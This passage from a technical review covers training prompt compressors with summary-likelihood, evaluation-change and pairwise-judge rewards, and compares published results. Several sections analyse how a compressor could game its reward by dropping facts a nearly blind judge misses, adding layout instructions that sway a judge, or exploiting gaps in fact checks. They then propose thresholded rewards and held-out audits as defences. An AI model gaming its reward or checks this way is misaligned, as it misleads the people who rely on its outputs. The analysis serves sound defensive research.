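The replacement reward uses a summary of the original transcript. A frozen model is given the shortened text, and the reward rises with the probability the model assigns to each token of the summary. An average log-probability of −0.5 gives a quality term of 0.67, and −1 gives 0.5. A bare list of answers helps less with this reward because the model has to predict whole sentences about who did what.

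A summary leaves out details, however, and deleting one of those details from the prompt barely lowers the quality term. Deleting a fact that the summary does mention may also lower it only a little. Suppose the fact takes up 5 of a summary's 100 tokens, and deleting it lowers the log-probability of each of those five from −0.5 to −3, while the other 95 stay at −0.5. The average falls to −0.625, and the quality term falls only from 0.67 to 0.62.

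The length term limits the damage because it penalises text that exceeds the target ratio but doesn't reward the compressor for deleting more once it has met the target.

The trained compressor mostly kept to its target ratios, but it didn't beat LLMLingua-2 on every task. At a target ratio of 0.3, 35% of answers about meetings were correct with the trained compressor, compared with 33% with LLMLingua-2. On LongBench, a collection of long documents, the trained compressor scored 19% and LLMLingua-2 scored 20%. The paper's claim that its compressor is better at all ratios is therefore too strong.

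The appendix also has an example of lost meaning. In the original transcript, a speaker says that one division missed its growth target and adds, "We believe this is due to increased competition". The trained compressor wrote "below target 10% due competition", which states the belief as fact. A summary might easily do the same, in which case the reward wouldn't penalise the change.

A rule can block one shortcut, but only imprecisely. *Thinking as Compression* (2026) trains a model to write notes on a long text for a given question, and gives no reward if the notes simply disclose the answer. Yet one of its examples of good notes includes the exact date the question asks for. When a question asks for a fact in the text, the relevant evidence and the answer can be the same words. A compressor that only selects existing sentences, like Tungsununtham and colleagues', can't write a list of guesses,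 though it can still leave out a fact.

### Learning from changes in an evaluation

A compressor can also learn from whether shortening a text changes a model's assessment of it. Larionov and Eger (2025) did this in *PromptOptMe*, with GPT-4o evaluating translations. GPT-4o reads a source text and its translation and marks the errors, which determine a score.

A small Llama 3.2 model first learned to list suspected translation errors and then shorten the source and the translation while keeping the passages with those errors. It then compressed each of 20,000 examples at eight levels, from keeping everything to keeping 30%, and GPT-4o scored every version. For each example, the preferred version was the one whose score was closest to the full text's score, with ties going to the shorter version, and the rejected version was the one whose score was furthest from it. The model then trained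 on these pairs with a method similar to DPO.

With the larger of the two compressors, total token use fell by a factor of 2.37, from 19 million to about 8.1 million. Most of this saving came from replacing GPT-4o's long instructions with a fixed shorter version, which alone reduced the total to 10.4 million. The compressor removed about 22% of the remaining tokens.

The compressor also improved the evaluation. With the shorter instructions alone, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores for English–German translations fell from 0.395 to 0.321. Adding the compressor raised it to 0.407. Results with other evaluators were less consistent. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation on English–Russian translations fell from 0.372 to 0.318.

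The preference pairs come from GPT-4o's scores, although the paper's abstract describes this as training on human preferences. The compressor therefore learns to preserve GPT-4o's assessment, including its mistakes. A single score can also stay the same when the errors behind it change. Keeping the suspected errors in the text reduces that risk, but requires training data with human-marked errors, which few other tasks have.

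The same approach could shorten a pairwise judge's input by favoring the shortest version that leaves the verdict unchanged. Judging would then take less compute, but the verdicts wouldn't be more accurate.

### How close published work comes to pairwise rewards

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published prompt compressor trained directly on a judge's pairwise verdicts. The closest case is a pointwise judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUMONE*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to summarise the long histories that AI agents build up as they work. They hid about half of each history and had a frozen model reconstruct it from the summary and the visible parts. A judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then compared each reconstructed passage with the original. It scored recall (how much of the original the reconstruction recovered) and precision (how much of the reconstruction the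 original supports). The reward was:

reward = average of (recall + precision) − λ × summary length / maximum length

This judge is more likely to detect omissions than one that compares two answers, because it is given the original passage and has to score how much of it is missing. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, agents solved 59% of the tasks using the summaries, 63% using their full histories, and 51% using summaries from the same small model before training. The loss was larger on LongMemEval-S, which tests recall of details from past conversations. The score fell from 0.77 with the full history to 0.47 with the summaries.

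Other work uses pairs of summaries but ranks them without a pairwise judge. *COMPASS* (2025) trained a summariser with DPO on 8,200 pairs, ranked by whether the agent completed its task and how many tokens the summary used. The summaries became 30% shorter, and the agent's success rate stayed about the same. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) scores several summaries made at the same point in a task, then uses the better and worse ones to rewrite the compressor's instructions rather than updating its weights.

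*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), for example, uses pairwise verdicts as rewards for open-ended writing, with each pair judged in both orders. A prompt compressor could be trained with the same kind of reward. The answering model would write one answer to the full prompt and one to each short version, and the judge would compare each short version's answer with the full prompt's answer. With 10,000 prompts and eight short versions of each, this takes 90,000 answers and 160,000 judge calls, two for each pair.

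### When leaving out a fact pays

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the reward is the chance that the judge prefers the answer to the compressed prompt, p, plus the share of tokens saved:

reward = p + s

If compression does no harm, p is 0.50. Suppose leaving out a fact lowers p to 0.45 with a judge that almost never detects omissions, and to 0.10 with one that detects them. With the first judge, p falls by 0.05, so the deletion increases the reward if it saves more than 5% of the tokens. With the second, p falls by 0.40, so the deletion has to save more than 40%.

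Few single facts take up 40% of a prompt, but many take up more than 5%. For example, if we count words instead of tokens, the original dinner request from the section on lost meaning has 40, the short version without the stove requirement has 15, and the repaired version with "stove only" has 17.

| Short version | Share saved | Reward, nearly blind judge | Reward, judge that sees omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
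| With "stove only" | 57.5% | 1.075 | 1.075 |
| Without it | 62.5% | 1.075 | 0.725 |

The requirement's two words are exactly 5% of the original, so with the nearly blind judge, the compressor gets the same reward whether it keeps or deletes them. If the requirement took five words, such as "cook only on the stove", deleting it would raise the reward by 0.075. Even a tiny gain can matter under GRPO, because in a group of two versions, the one with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 whether it leads by 0.4 or by 0.01.

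The judges that Fox and colleagues tested on medical notes behaved more like the nearly blind judge, so the lower threshold is a realistic concern. The figure of 0.45 is invented, however.

A judge that detects omissions doesn't fully solve the problem, because p can't fall below zero. Once the first missing fact has lowered p to 0.10, deleting everything else can lower it by at most another 0.10. An empty prompt that always loses would get a reward of 0 + 1 = 1, more than the 0.95 for a harmless cut of 45%.

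Giving length a smaller weight raises both thresholds. At a tenth of the weight, a deletion has to save 50% of the tokens to raise the reward with the nearly blind judge, and none can raise it with the other judge. But cutting harmless padding that makes up 10% of a prompt would then add only 0.01 to the reward, which is small compared with the random variation in a judge's verdicts.

### A proposed reward

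A quality threshold avoids trading facts for tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) uses a strict version to shorten models' reasoning: it penalises length only on problems where every sampled answer is correct. A prompt compressor could follow the same principle:

- If the short prompt passes the quality checks, reward = 1 + s, with no further bonus once s reaches the target saving.
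- If it fails, reward = −s.

Prompts that pass receive a reward of at least 1 and prompts that fail receive at most 0, so extra savings can't make up for a detected failure. As in Tungsununtham and colleagues' reward, the penalty for failing grows with the amount of text cut, so restoring text raises the reward even when every attempt fails. The limit on the bonus follows Zakazov and colleagues. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, so a team should try it on a small scale first.

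To pass, a short prompt would have to keep every critical fact, add nothing that the original doesn't support, and lead to answers that the judge doesn't clearly rate as worse. It would earn no extra reward for beating the original. Otherwise the compressor could do the pairwise equivalent of listing possible answers by adding instructions such as "use headings and give plenty of detail", which take only a few tokens and might sway a judge that favours layout or length.

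Even a short prompt that doesn't make answers worse will lose some comparisons by chance. A team should therefore average the verdicts on several answers per short prompt and, as in the acceptance test, set the threshold by comparing the original prompt with itself. Using four answers would roughly halve the noise but require four times as much answering and judging.

*MatrixReward* (2026) asks its judge about one quality at a time and tells it not to treat length or formatting as evidence unless the question concerns them. A compressor's judge could be asked separately whether the answer meets every requirement in the original prompt. If the judge's output is still unreadable after three attempts, *MatrixReward* gives the whole group the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by disrupting the judge.

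The fact check can discourage omissions without catching every one. In the dinner example, if the other checks pass, the complete version earns 1.575. The version without "stove only" earns 1.625 if the check misses the omission and −0.625 if it catches it. At the rates of Fox and colleagues' four-step method (about 40% of critical omissions caught, 2.7% false alarms), the complete version would earn about 1.52 on average and the incomplete one about 0.73.

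This only works if the check's misses are spread across all kinds of facts. If the check catches most omissions but always misses a dropped "only" or "might", the compressor can always increase its reward by deleting those words. A team should therefore measure the check's detection rate for each kind of damage before training.

Fact checks could also become the largest expense. Fox and colleagues' method cost $0.14 per note with a shared list of facts. At that price, checking eight versions of each of 10,000 prompts would cost $11,200, or less if the prompts are short. Checking only the versions that pass the judge would also reduce the cost.

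### Checks outside the reward

A compressor can learn to exploit errors in both the judge and the fact check, so the team also needs an evaluation that isn't used in training. A second judge, from a different model family, should regularly assess the compressor's output on prompts it hasn't trained on. This judge should check each compressed prompt against the original for missing requirements, as well as comparing answers.

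*CompactionRL* (2026) includes a similar check on summaries of agents' work. Claude Opus 5 scored how accurately the trained model's summaries kept the task's requirements, with three runs per summary. The average was 4.00 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for a model trained without summarising. Such scores can reveal a decline, but they don't show which requirements are missing.

A compressor that works at one compression level can fail at a stronger one, so people should check the results at each level. With Zakazov and colleagues' compressor, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 72% at a target ratio of 0.5, 46% at 0.3 and 13% at 0.1. On meeting transcripts, accuracy fell from 43% at 0.5 to 20% at 0.1, while BERTScore, a measure of similarity, only fell from 0.911 to 0.878. A team that averaged results across levels, or tracked only similarity, could easily miss these drops in accuracy.

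For each compression level, people could read 100 random pairs of full and short prompts, with a list of the facts each short prompt should keep. If they find no critical omissions at a level, the 95% upper limit on the rate of critical omissions is about 3%. Three levels would take 300 pairs. The team can then set the compressor's target to the strongest level that passes, and repeat the audit after any further training.
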